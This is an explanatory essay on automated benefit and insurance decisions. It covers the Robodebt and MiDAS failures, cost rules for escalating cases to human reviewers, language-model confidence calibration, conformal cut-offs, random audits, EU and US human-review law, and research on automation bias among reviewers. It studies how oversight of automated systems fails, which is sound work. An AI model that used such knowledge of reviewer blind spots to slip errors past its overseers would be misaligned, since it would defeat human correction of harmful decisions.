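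Suppose a woman had no job for the first 13 fortnights of a year, correctly reported no earnings and received benefits, then earned A$26,000 over the remaining 13. The formula spread her earnings evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and so assigned A$13,000 to the months when she had earned nothing. It was accurate for people with steady wages but wrong for people with irregular work, who were especially likely to need benefits.

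Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved a class action settlement in 2021, found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million. The government refunded the money and paid A$112 million in compensation. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

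Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud automatically. The software compared people's claims with their employers' records. When the two conflicted, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the claimant no longer used. If the claimant did not reply within ten days, the software recorded fraud, although fraud requires intent and a missing reply does not establish it. The agency then demanded four times the disputed benefits as a penalty.

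The agency later reviewed 40,195 fraud findings that MiDAS had made by itself and concluded that 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 findings made with some staff involvement, 44% were wrong. The state refunded about $21 million and in 2022 agreed to a $20 million settlement.

Defenders of coded rules can fairly reply that the rules were bad, and that officials would have discovered this by testing them on cases with known correct outcomes. Deterministic code also made the damage easier to repair, because every averaged debt in Australia rested on the same calculation, so the government could refund them as a group. But both systems were repeatable, and that did not protect the people accused. Being able to test a rule helps only if someone runs the test and has the authority to stop the scheme when the rule fails.

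### Standards that resist coding

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to express in code because legislators deliberately left them vague to allow for context.

Bae's study includes an example from Germany, where hospitals may perform certain complex procedures only if they expect to do a minimum number each year. An insurer can reject a hospital's forecast if it has "justified substantial doubts". A program that checked only past numbers would refuse every hospital that had fallen below the minimum. But after considering the circumstances, insurers let 34% of such hospital sites continue at the start of the four-year study and 64% at the end.

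Code can still handle parts of a standard. For the refill, a medical board could list symptoms that always require a clinician, such as swelling of the face, and line 5 could escalate the request whenever the patient reports one. A symptom that isn't on the list might still be harmful, so the list would be safe to use for escalating requests but not for approving them.

### Which parts of a decision suit a rule

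A rule works well for the refill's permitted list, residence requirement and twelve-month limit, because a reliable record contains each fact. It works for the dose only if the patient confirms what she takes, and a person still has to judge the cough.

Whether a precise rule is worth writing also depends on how many cases it will decide. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Louis Kaplow's argument that rules cost more to make than standards but less to apply. A service that handles thousands of similar refills can recover the cost of writing and testing a precise rule, but an agency that decides three unusual grants a year probably can't.

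A rule should also use recorded facts, not the program's estimates. Robodebt's arithmetic was correct, but it used fortnightly averages instead of what people had actually earned each fortnight. When a necessary fact is missing, the program should prompt for it or escalate the request. It should not treat the gap as proof against the applicant, as MiDAS did with unanswered questionnaires.

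## Choosing which requests go to a person

Escalating every doubtful request takes up staff time and makes eligible patients wait, but without any escalation the gate must approve or refuse requests even when the right decision is unclear. The threshold formula allowed only those two outcomes. Adding human review replaces its single threshold with two limits, and requests that fall between them go to a reviewer.

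### The three-outcome rule

As before, approving a request costs p × C_FA on average and refusing it costs (1 − p) × C_FR, where p is the chance that it fails the legal conditions and C_FA and C_FR are the costs of a false approval and a false refusal. Let a review cost r whatever the value of p, and suppose for now that the reviewer is always right. The cheapest choice is therefore to

approve if p < r / C_FA,

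refuse if p > 1 − r / C_FR,

and escalate in between.

If a false approval costs $5,000, a false refusal $500 and a review $40, the gate should approve requests with less than a 0.8% chance of failing, refuse those above 92% and send the rest to a reviewer. Under the two-outcome rule, it would refuse a request with a 20% chance of failing, at an average cost of $400. Sending that request to a reviewer costs $40. Some requests are worth reviewing as long as a review costs less than about $455, which is the expected cost of either automatic decision at the two-outcome rule's 9% threshold.

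The cost of a review should include the applicant's wait. If she waits two days and each day costs her $10, r rises to $60 and the limits become 1.2% and 88%.

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 on optical character recognition. Chow gave the machine a "reject option", which let it decline to classify a character. If all errors cost the same, Chow's rule needs only one cut-off, and the machine passes a case on when the chance of error exceeds the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. If errors differ in cost, each answer needs its own cut-off. The refill gate should approve a request only when the estimated probability that it meets the conditions is at least 99.2%, but it can refuse when the estimated probability that the request fails them is at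 least 92%.

### When the reviewer can be wrong

Now suppose the reviewer is right only 90% of the time, for good and bad requests alike. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of review. If a is the reviewer's accuracy, an escalated request costs

r + (1 − a) × [p × C_FA + (1 − p) × C_FR].

With a = 0.9 and the costs above, this comes to $90 + $450 × p.

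| Chance that the request fails (p) | Approve | Refuse | Perfect reviewer | Reviewer right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $25 | $498 | $40 | $92 |
| 5% | $250 | $475 | $40 | $113 |
| 20% | $1,000 | $400 | $40 | $180 |
| 60% | $3,000 | $200 | $40 | $360 |
| 95% | $4,750 | $25 | $40 | $518 |

The limits become about 2% and 43%, so far fewer requests are worth escalating when the reviewer can make mistakes. The upper limit moves most because the reviewer wrongly approves one bad request in ten. Each of those mistakes costs $5,000, and an automatic refusal would have avoided it. At p = 60%, they account for $300 of the $360 expected cost of review. If the reviewer's accuracy fell to about 54%, no request would be worth escalating at these costs.

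Yu and colleagues also derive a simpler test. Reviewing a group of cases raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on that group. They checked this with simulated reviewers and a program that predicted when a river would be too warm for salmon. The program was right on 93% of the cases it escalated. Reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered the system's accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. An agency therefore has to measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases they will receive, which are usually harder than average.

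### How well a model's confidence predicts its errors

The rule works only if p is calibrated, and with these costs calibration matters most near zero, where the gate approves automatically. Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities without text, rounds them to two decimals. In *Typed Decision Models*, a review of the first 28 papers on such models, Tang and Zheng (2026) report that the lowest value in 2.4 million answers was 0.01. A gate that approved requests only when Jev's raw probability of failure was below 0.8% would never approve anything.

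An operator can correct raw scores by replacing them with the failure rates it finds among labelled cases. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to extract details from Texas police crash reports and had people judge 2,416 of its answers. Its probabilities overstated how often the details appeared, and recalibrating them on the human labels cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3. However, an operator needs many labels to verify a very low limit. To show with 95% confidence that requests scored 0.01 fail less than 0.8% of the time, it would need more than 370 such cases with no failures.

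With other language models, a developer can use a stated score, use the probabilities of the possible answers, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and poorly on another, so a threshold chosen for one signal should not be used with another.

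The quality of stated confidence varies widely between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them deliberately unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It scored them by the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so lower is better. Guessing among the four options and reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five of the 15 models scored worse than guessing. Scores also depend on how many questions a model answers correctly.

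Results on legal questions are more worrying for the use of language models as gates. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), 31.7% of Meta AI's answers were wrong despite a stated confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The share was 15.0% for Perplexity and 6.7% for ChatGPT with GPT-5.2.

Token probabilities, which the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, can be more informative than the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models state almost complete confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right, while their token probabilities separate right from wrong answers much better. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a token-probability score ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 84% of the time, and about 88% after extra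 training. Such a score can help decide which cases people review first, but good ranking does not make the probabilities accurate enough for the cost formula.

On hard questions, agreement across repeated answers is only a weak sign that the answer is correct. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 students had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, 50 for each question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level science questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of them. GPT-4.1 is now old, but Ding found the same overconfidence in a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.7. Ding also compared agreement, stated confidence and token probability as signs of a correct answer on 50 of the science questions, and none was clearly the best.

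Even when a model's confidence is a good signal of its errors, the threshold for escalating a case has to be set again for each task. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had Jev choose the better of two AI answers and sent the choice to GPT-6 when Jev's confidence was below 90%. This sent GPT-6 31.5% of the 1,610 choices, including 85% of Jev's errors, and the combined system was slightly more accurate than GPT-6 alone. But to stay within half a point of GPT-6's accuracy, Jev needed to escalate nothing on one set of ordinary comparisons and 90% of cases on a set of difficult problems. No threshold could have separated Jev's right answers from its wrong ones when the task was to spot false claims in prose without a reference text. Its confidence on that task averaged 91%, but its answers matched the human labels only 53.5% of the time.

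### Setting a cut-off from labelled cases

Conformal selective prediction sets the cut-off from labelled cases, so it does not need calibrated probabilities. Suppose clinicians have labelled 99 past refill messages "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" for new symptoms, and the model was not trained on them. For each message, the program calculates 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label, so the result is high when the model did badly.

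The operator then picks a target error rate, say 10%, and the program sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest. In general, with n labelled cases and a target of α, it takes the result in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. If this value is 0.75, the program keeps every label for a new message that has a probability of at least 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. If exactly one label remains, the program uses it. Otherwise it escalates the message.

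The message from the patient with the dry cough got 0.62 for "no", 0.30 for "yes" and 0.08 for "cannot tell". Two labels pass the cut-off, so the message goes to a clinician. A message with 0.94 for "no" would have only one label above the cut-off, so it would not need a clinician.

If new messages resemble the labelled ones, the correct label passes the cut-off at least 90% of the time. The program can use a wrong label only when the correct one does not pass, so at most 10% of all messages get a wrong automatic label. Because that 10% is a share of all messages, including those that clinicians handle, the error rate among automatic labels can be higher. If half of all messages go to clinicians, up to 20% of the automatic labels could be wrong.

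The method also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. If 5% of requests fail the conditions, a gate that approves every request is wrong on only 5% of them and meets a 10% error target. A designer can prevent this by applying the target separately to requests that meet the conditions and requests that fail them.

### One cut-off can fail a whole group

A cut-off that meets its error target on average can miss it badly for some groups of people. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Navya, 2026) tested this with a simple classifier that sorted news articles in 16 languages used in Africa by topic. With one cut-off for all languages and a target of excluding the correct label 10% of the time, the correct label passed 90.2% of the time overall, but 96.4% of the time in Nigerian Pidgin and only 77.5% in Somali. The shared cut-off mostly reflected the languages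 that were easier to classify, so it was too lenient for Somali. The system escalated only 9.5% of Somali articles, and about one in five of its automatic Somali labels was wrong.

A separate cut-off for each language brought every language to between 89.1% and 91.0%. Automatic Somali labels were then 94.4% correct, but the system escalated 42.9% of Somali articles. Across all the news articles, escalations rose only from 6.6% to 10.1%. Between 100 and 200 labelled examples per language were enough.

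The pooled cut-off did worst on tweets in Oromo, a language absent from the training data. The system automatically assigned sentiment labels to 9.3% of these tweets, and only 33.8% of those labels were correct, no better than guessing among three options. About 6% of all Oromo tweets received a wrong automatic label, within the 10% limit. An operator who checked only that limit would have missed the failure, so the error rate among automatic decisions also needs to be checked.

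The classifier was not a language model, but the method uses only its probabilities, so a gate built on a language model could fail in the same way. Separate cut-offs also replace one inequality with another. If a refill service escalated 43% of requests in one language and 5% in another, speakers of the first would have to wait for a clinician far more often. The service could hire reviewers who speak that language or collect data to improve the model, but lowering the standard would let the wrong answers through again.

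### Training a model to decide when to escalate

Confidence measures how likely the model is to be wrong, not whether a person would do better. In learned deferral, developers train a program on past decisions to predict when handing a case to a person will improve the outcome. In principle, the program could learn that clinicians are good at judging coughs but often overlook a changed dose.

Yu and colleagues compared learned deferral with Chow's rule on their river forecasts. A missed warm day cost 100 units, a false alarm cost 3 and an expert's review cost 1. Chow's rule cost 0.416 units a day, while two versions of learned deferral cost 1.048 and 1.310. Both learned versions therefore did worse than having a perfect expert review every day, which would have cost 1 unit a day.

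The test put learned deferral at a disadvantage. The researchers kept the original forecasting program fixed, whereas the published methods train it together with the deferral program. They also had only 707 training examples, with simulated experts. They trained a separate program to predict forecasting errors, which ranked the errors slightly better than confidence did but still cost 0.567 a day. That program beat Chow's rule with six of the 13 forecasting models they tried. An agency with few reviewed cases should probably start with Chow's rule and adopt a learned rule only if it lowers costs on later cases.

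Developers can also train the model to answer "to be decided". Chandrasekaran (2026) trained a small model this way in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, and it was right on 82.6% of test cases. It recognised cases to defer less reliably than it recognised a clear "yes" or "no".

### When there are too few reviewers

If staff cannot review every request between the two limits, they should review those where review saves the most money, even if p is far from 50%. With the refill costs and a perfect reviewer, reviewing a request at 50% saves $210, because the gate would otherwise refuse it at an average cost of $250. Reviewing one at 9% saves about $410, because approving and refusing automatically are both expensive there. An operator can prioritize these requests by raising r in the formula until the number of escalations matches the staff available.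 For example, setting r to $200 narrows the limits to 4% and 60%.

The benefit of a review also depends on whether the reviewer can fix the error. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested ways of choosing which 20% of 720 answers to review, when half of the answers were wrong. Ranking by risk alone left 88.1% of the wrong answers uncorrected, compared with 71.6% when the ranking also considered how serious each error was and how easily the evidence could correct it. Both methods selected almost the same number of wrong answers for review, but the second selected about 102 correctable ones instead of 43.

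The researchers, who work for the company Tynapse, created the errors and defined which ones a reviewer could correct, so real reviewers may not produce a gain of the same size. Their ranking also has a drawback for regulated decisions. It left every answer that overstated the scope of its evidence unreviewed, because such errors are hard to fix, and the uncorrected errors were more serious on average. A refill service that ranked requests this way might review doses, which are easy to correct, and never review the coughs. The service could avoid this by reserving some review time for each kind of request.

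An average can also hide how much review a particular task needs. In the Texas crash study, Rafe and Das calculated what share of the records flagged by Jev a person would have to read for 90% of the flags to be right. According to Tang and Zheng, the share was 0.8% for all the details combined but up to 72% for some individual details. Rafe and Das counted only flagged records because most details were rare, so a model that flagged nothing would have been right about almost every record. A gate that receives few bad requests could likewise be right about almost all of them without refusing any, so its operator should set a separate target for refusals.

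### Confident errors and random audits

Suppose the model reads "I feel fine" in the patient's message, overlooks the cough, and gives a 99.5% probability that she has no new symptoms. Every rule above would accept that answer. Lowering the limit for approval would send many other requests to a person before this one, which would be sent only when the gate approved almost nothing automatically.

Such errors are common among current models' mistakes. On two sets of comparisons, Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 made 41% and 25% of its errors with at least 90% confidence. The shares were 53% and 68% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 21% and 12% for Jev. Sending only cases below 90% confidence to a person would have let all these errors through.

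A system can catch most of its mistakes and still deliver confident errors. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a system that delivered 35–43% of answers without review. These answers contained 9% of all the errors, but 10–12% of the delivered answers were wrong. The error rate among delivered answers is the relevant figure for a patient whose request the gate decides automatically.

Asking another model may not catch a confident error. In one study that Tang and Zheng review, other language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on its most confident errors. Repeating the question or changing it slightly may not help either. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) made small changes to the internal numbers of three open models and found no clear sign that the changes disturbed confident errors more than confident correct answers. But Okutomi identified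 the confident errors with a different model, GPT-4.1 mini, so the test is only indirect evidence about the open models' own errors.

Okutomi also used 532 yes-or-no questions in 11 subjects to compare ways of finding the subjects where GPT-4.1 mini would benefit from more caution. Measures based only on the model's confidence were useless for this, but its actual error rate in each subject was a good guide. Letting the model decline to answer cut confident errors from 21.1% of all questions to 2.8%, but it then answered only 43% of the questions. An operator can learn the error rates only by having people check decided cases, including those the model answered with high confidence.

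The operator should audit a random sample of automatic decisions. If 1% of the gate's automatic approvals are wrong, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one error. If one approval in a thousand is wrong, the same chance requires a sample of about 3,000. Even a large sample can miss errors confined to a small group, so the operator should also draw cases from each language or type of request. Refusals need a separate sample, and the auditors should decide each case before they see the model's answer.

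Reviewing uncertain cases usually finds more errors per hour than an audit does, and an audit of a few hundred requests corrects very few decisions directly. But without an audit, the operator gets labels only for the cases that the gate escalated. It then cannot tell whether a score of 0.01 still means a 1% chance of failure, or whether a conformal cut-off still fits the requests that arrive.

### Refusals that should always go to a person

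Some people argue that software should never refuse certain requests, however high the score, because a refused applicant may be owed reasons and a chance to respond. Medicare's WISeR pilot does not let software refuse any request.

The three-outcome rule can show what such a policy costs. Suppose 300 requests score above the 92% limit, and 3% of them actually meet the conditions. Automatically refusing all 300 would wrongly refuse nine people, at a total cost of $4,500. Reviewing them all would cost $12,000 and, if the reviewer is perfect, prevent all nine false refusals, at about $1,330 each. The $500 that the formula assigns to a false refusal may be too low if the patient cannot safely go without the refused treatment.

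Reviewer mistakes add to the cost of reviewing every refusal. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time would wrongly approve about 29 of the 291 bad requests, at a cost of roughly $145,000. This is the strongest objection to the policy, but the estimate depends on the reviewer erring as often on clear cases as on difficult ones. If the error rate on the 291 requests were 1%, wrong approvals would cost about $15,000.

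Mandatory review is most justified when the refusal depends on a standard such as "medically necessary" or on facts that a model extracted from free text. It is also well justified when a wrong refusal would do serious harm before anyone could correct it. A reviewer adds much less when a reliable record shows that the medicine is not on the permitted list. If the refusal depends on an address that may be out of date, the patient first needs a way to correct the record.

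## What the law asks of human review and what reviewers do

Sending every refusal to a person protects applicants only if that person identifies the mistaken ones. Laws in Europe and the United States require human review of some automated decisions. These laws describe who the reviewer must be and what powers the reviewer must have, but they don't set how many errors the reviewer must catch.

### When a score is already the decision

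Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that EU or national law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

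The word "solely" seems to let a company avoid the rule by paying an employee to approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines from 2018. They wrote that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after a negative assessment from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the agency had reached it, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

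The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have obtained an explanation from either party, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, having officially decided nothing, would not have owed an explanation. By the same reasoning, a vendor whose model marks claims "does not appear to meet criteria" might legally be making the decision even though an insurer's employee signs it. However, the Court did not specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score, and the case concerned a calculated probability rather than a written recommendation.

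In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 with a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company could then rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even if an employee could have made it. The EU's data protection bodies want to keep the prohibition in principle. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states dropped the change. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their position in October 2026, but talks could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own. As of early December 2026, Article 22 still applies as written.

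### What the AI Act will require

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (current text from the European Commission) describes the reviewer's job in more detail. Companies that supply a high-risk AI system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. Those people must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

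High-risk uses under the EU AI Act include hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The Act also lists public authorities' decisions about essential benefits. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

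A reviewer who is aware of a bias may still not resist it, and much of what causes the bias is outside the supplier's control. A software company can put a warning on the screen, but the agency that buys the system decides whether each official handles 20 files a day or 400. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects design and working context as causes of the bias. The Act requires the buyer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi find in *Better together* (2025) that the Act lacks rules on how an organisation should arrange oversight.

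Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can waive this for police and border authorities. The Act has no equivalent requirement for a refused benefit or loan.

### Who must sign a medical denial

American rules on health insurance focus on the reviewer's profession. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still approve requests automatically.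 Because SB 1120 is a state insurance law, it does not apply to employers that pay their staff's medical bills themselves.

Federal rules require a similar expert review of medical-necessity denials in Medicare Advantage, and the WISeR pilot requires one in traditional Medicare. Under an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026, the doctor must also exercise independent judgment and may not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.

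The European and American rules are based on the assumption that a person with enough authority, time and information will notice and correct the machine's errors. The rules mostly guarantee the authority, and do less to guarantee the time and information. A doctor who may overturn any recommendation still needs to review the file, and none of these laws sets a minimum time for that review.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

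In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how Cigna, a large American insurer, had met a requirement for medical review. Over two months in 2022, the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor told the reporters. ProPublica also found that a doctor could sign off 50 denials in ten seconds.

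Cigna's tool, which was not a language model, compared the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses the company would pay for, and sent mismatches to a doctor in batches. Cigna disputed the report and replied that these reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment, but the patient could still receive the bill.

The doctors had the authority and licence that such rules require, so a regulator who checked only for a signature would have found nothing wrong. A record of how long each file was open would have revealed the problem, but it can expose only the worst cases, because a doctor can spend ten minutes on a file and still defer to the software.

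### Professionals given a discriminatory adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested what reviewers do when they have more time. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. Recruiters earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums, and bankers earned more if theirs had returned more money.

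Of the professionals, 460 chose without help. The others saw grades from one of two versions of a statistical model, not a language model. The "generic" version used the applicants' gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version did not receive either. The researchers told each group which version it had, and warned the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

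Despite that warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory version as closely as the fair one, and neither very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

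The weak influence still reversed the direction of gender discrimination. Professionals who chose without help favoured women, those advised by the fair model showed no gender preference, and those advised by the generic model favoured men. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove nationality bias. The professionals often overrode the advice, but their overrides did not cancel the discrimination in it.

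The participants' pay gave them little reason to correct discrimination. Most would have earned more by always following either model, and by the researchers' measure the generic model predicted performance more accurately than the other (about 92% against 85%). The experiment therefore shows people failing to correct profitable discrimination, which is different from failing to spot a mistake. Many real reviewers are in the same position. In later interviews, 13 of the participants put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair and did not seem willing to challenge its guidelines.

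### Résumés and a biased recommendation

Reviewers followed biased advice much more closely in a 2025 American experiment. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations. They matched the résumés for quality and used names and memberships to signal that a candidate was white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. They simulated the AI recommendations, basing the levels of racial bias partly on estimates from real AI systems.

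People given no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, people chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Some were swayed even though they considered the recommendations poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype.

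People followed the machine more closely in Wilson and colleagues' résumé study than in the Commission's experiment, probably because the tasks differed. The candidates in the résumé study were equally good, so following the advice seemed to have no downside and settled a choice that was otherwise hard to make. The applicants in the Commission's experiment differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals other grounds for choosing. If that explanation is right, reviewers will be most easily led in borderline cases, which are the ones a gate escalates. No one in either study had to apply a legal test to a full file, so the 90% and 55% figures are not estimates of how often a clinician would defer to a refill service's model.

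### How selective a reviewer has to be

A reviewer who overrides the machine often is not necessarily helping. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right ones that she mistakenly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong ones removes 20 errors, but if she also overturns 2% of the 950 right ones, she adds 19. The agency ends up with 49 errors instead of 50. At this error rate, review reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the model were wrong in 1% of cases, she would have to be more than 99 times as likely.

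If a reviewer overturned right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, she would add more errors than she removed whenever the model was right more than half the time. An agency that reports only how often its staff override the software has therefore not shown that review works. It needs to measure separately how often they override wrong recommendations and how often they override right ones, which it can do only with cases where it knows the right answer.

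### Why reviewers miss errors

Expertise gives only partial protection against automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

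People also overlook what a machine fails to flag. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task with instruments that showed every important event. Volunteers without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events, while those with an aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag, although they had the same instruments. Similarly, a clinician who reads a model's summary of a refill request could miss the patient's cough if the summary omits it, even if the patient's original message is one click away.

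Workload makes this worse. In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people who only had to monitor an automated system detected its failures well, but people who also had other tasks missed many. Mello and colleagues note that insurance staff often work under extreme time pressure and may not know enough about AI to recognise its errors. They cite one large insurer with 1,000 AI tools, too many for anyone to oversee properly.

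A more accurate model can make its reviewer less accurate, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewers of language-model decisions behave similarly, they will catch a much larger share of errors in a trial where half the recommendations are wrong than they will at work.

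A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may also check only whether it is defensible, instead of deciding the case herself. Under a standard such as "medically necessary", a refusal and an approval may both be defensible, so she would uphold whichever the model proposed.

Finally, reviewers can expect blame for disagreeing with an AI system. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56% sided with the patient. When an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed, 73% did. Employers can also press reviewers to follow the system. In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. UnitedHealth replied that the tool was a guide and did not decide coverage.

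A reviewer who agrees with the system can also be blamed for a failure she had little chance of preventing. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch report by the EU's data protection supervisor, uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for this. The phrase compares the reviewer to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because she protects the system by taking the blame.

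### Can a review requirement make things worse?

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, others stressed that officials could depart from the software's advice, and others required "meaningful" human input. Green compared the policies with research on how people use advice from software and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies require.

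Green's second, more serious conclusion is that requiring human review can remove the main objection to using an algorithm without making it safer. A legislature that doubts whether an algorithm is fit for a decision may allow it anyway because an official will check each result, even though the official may be unable to find the errors. The requirement also lets the agency and the vendor blame the official when something goes wrong.

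In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review by psychologists and other researchers, finds strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a person is involved, but limited evidence that the person reduces its risks. For example, patients may trust an AI's diagnosis more because a doctor has approved it, even if the doctor never changes any of the AI's diagnoses.

Green would therefore move the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it. Under such a rule, Cigna could hardly have shown convincingly in advance how many wrong denials its doctors would catch by spending 1.2 seconds on each.

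### Reviewers who did catch errors

One reply to Green is that some reviewers do catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child abuse hotline see a computed risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families, and nobody told the staff. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and found that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

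A later study of the same hotline, by Cheng and colleagues (2022), compared the staff's decisions with those that would have resulted from the score alone. The score alone would have led to investigations of Black children more often than of white children, with a gap of 20%. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%.

The hotline differs from Cigna's reviews in ways that may explain the result. The staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had information that the score left out or got wrong. They decided one case at a time, and deciding was their main job. In the refill example, a clinician who can message the patient about her cough has a similar advantage over one who sees only the model's summary.

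Wider evidence supports this explanation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. But when people alone were better than the AI, the combination did better than either.

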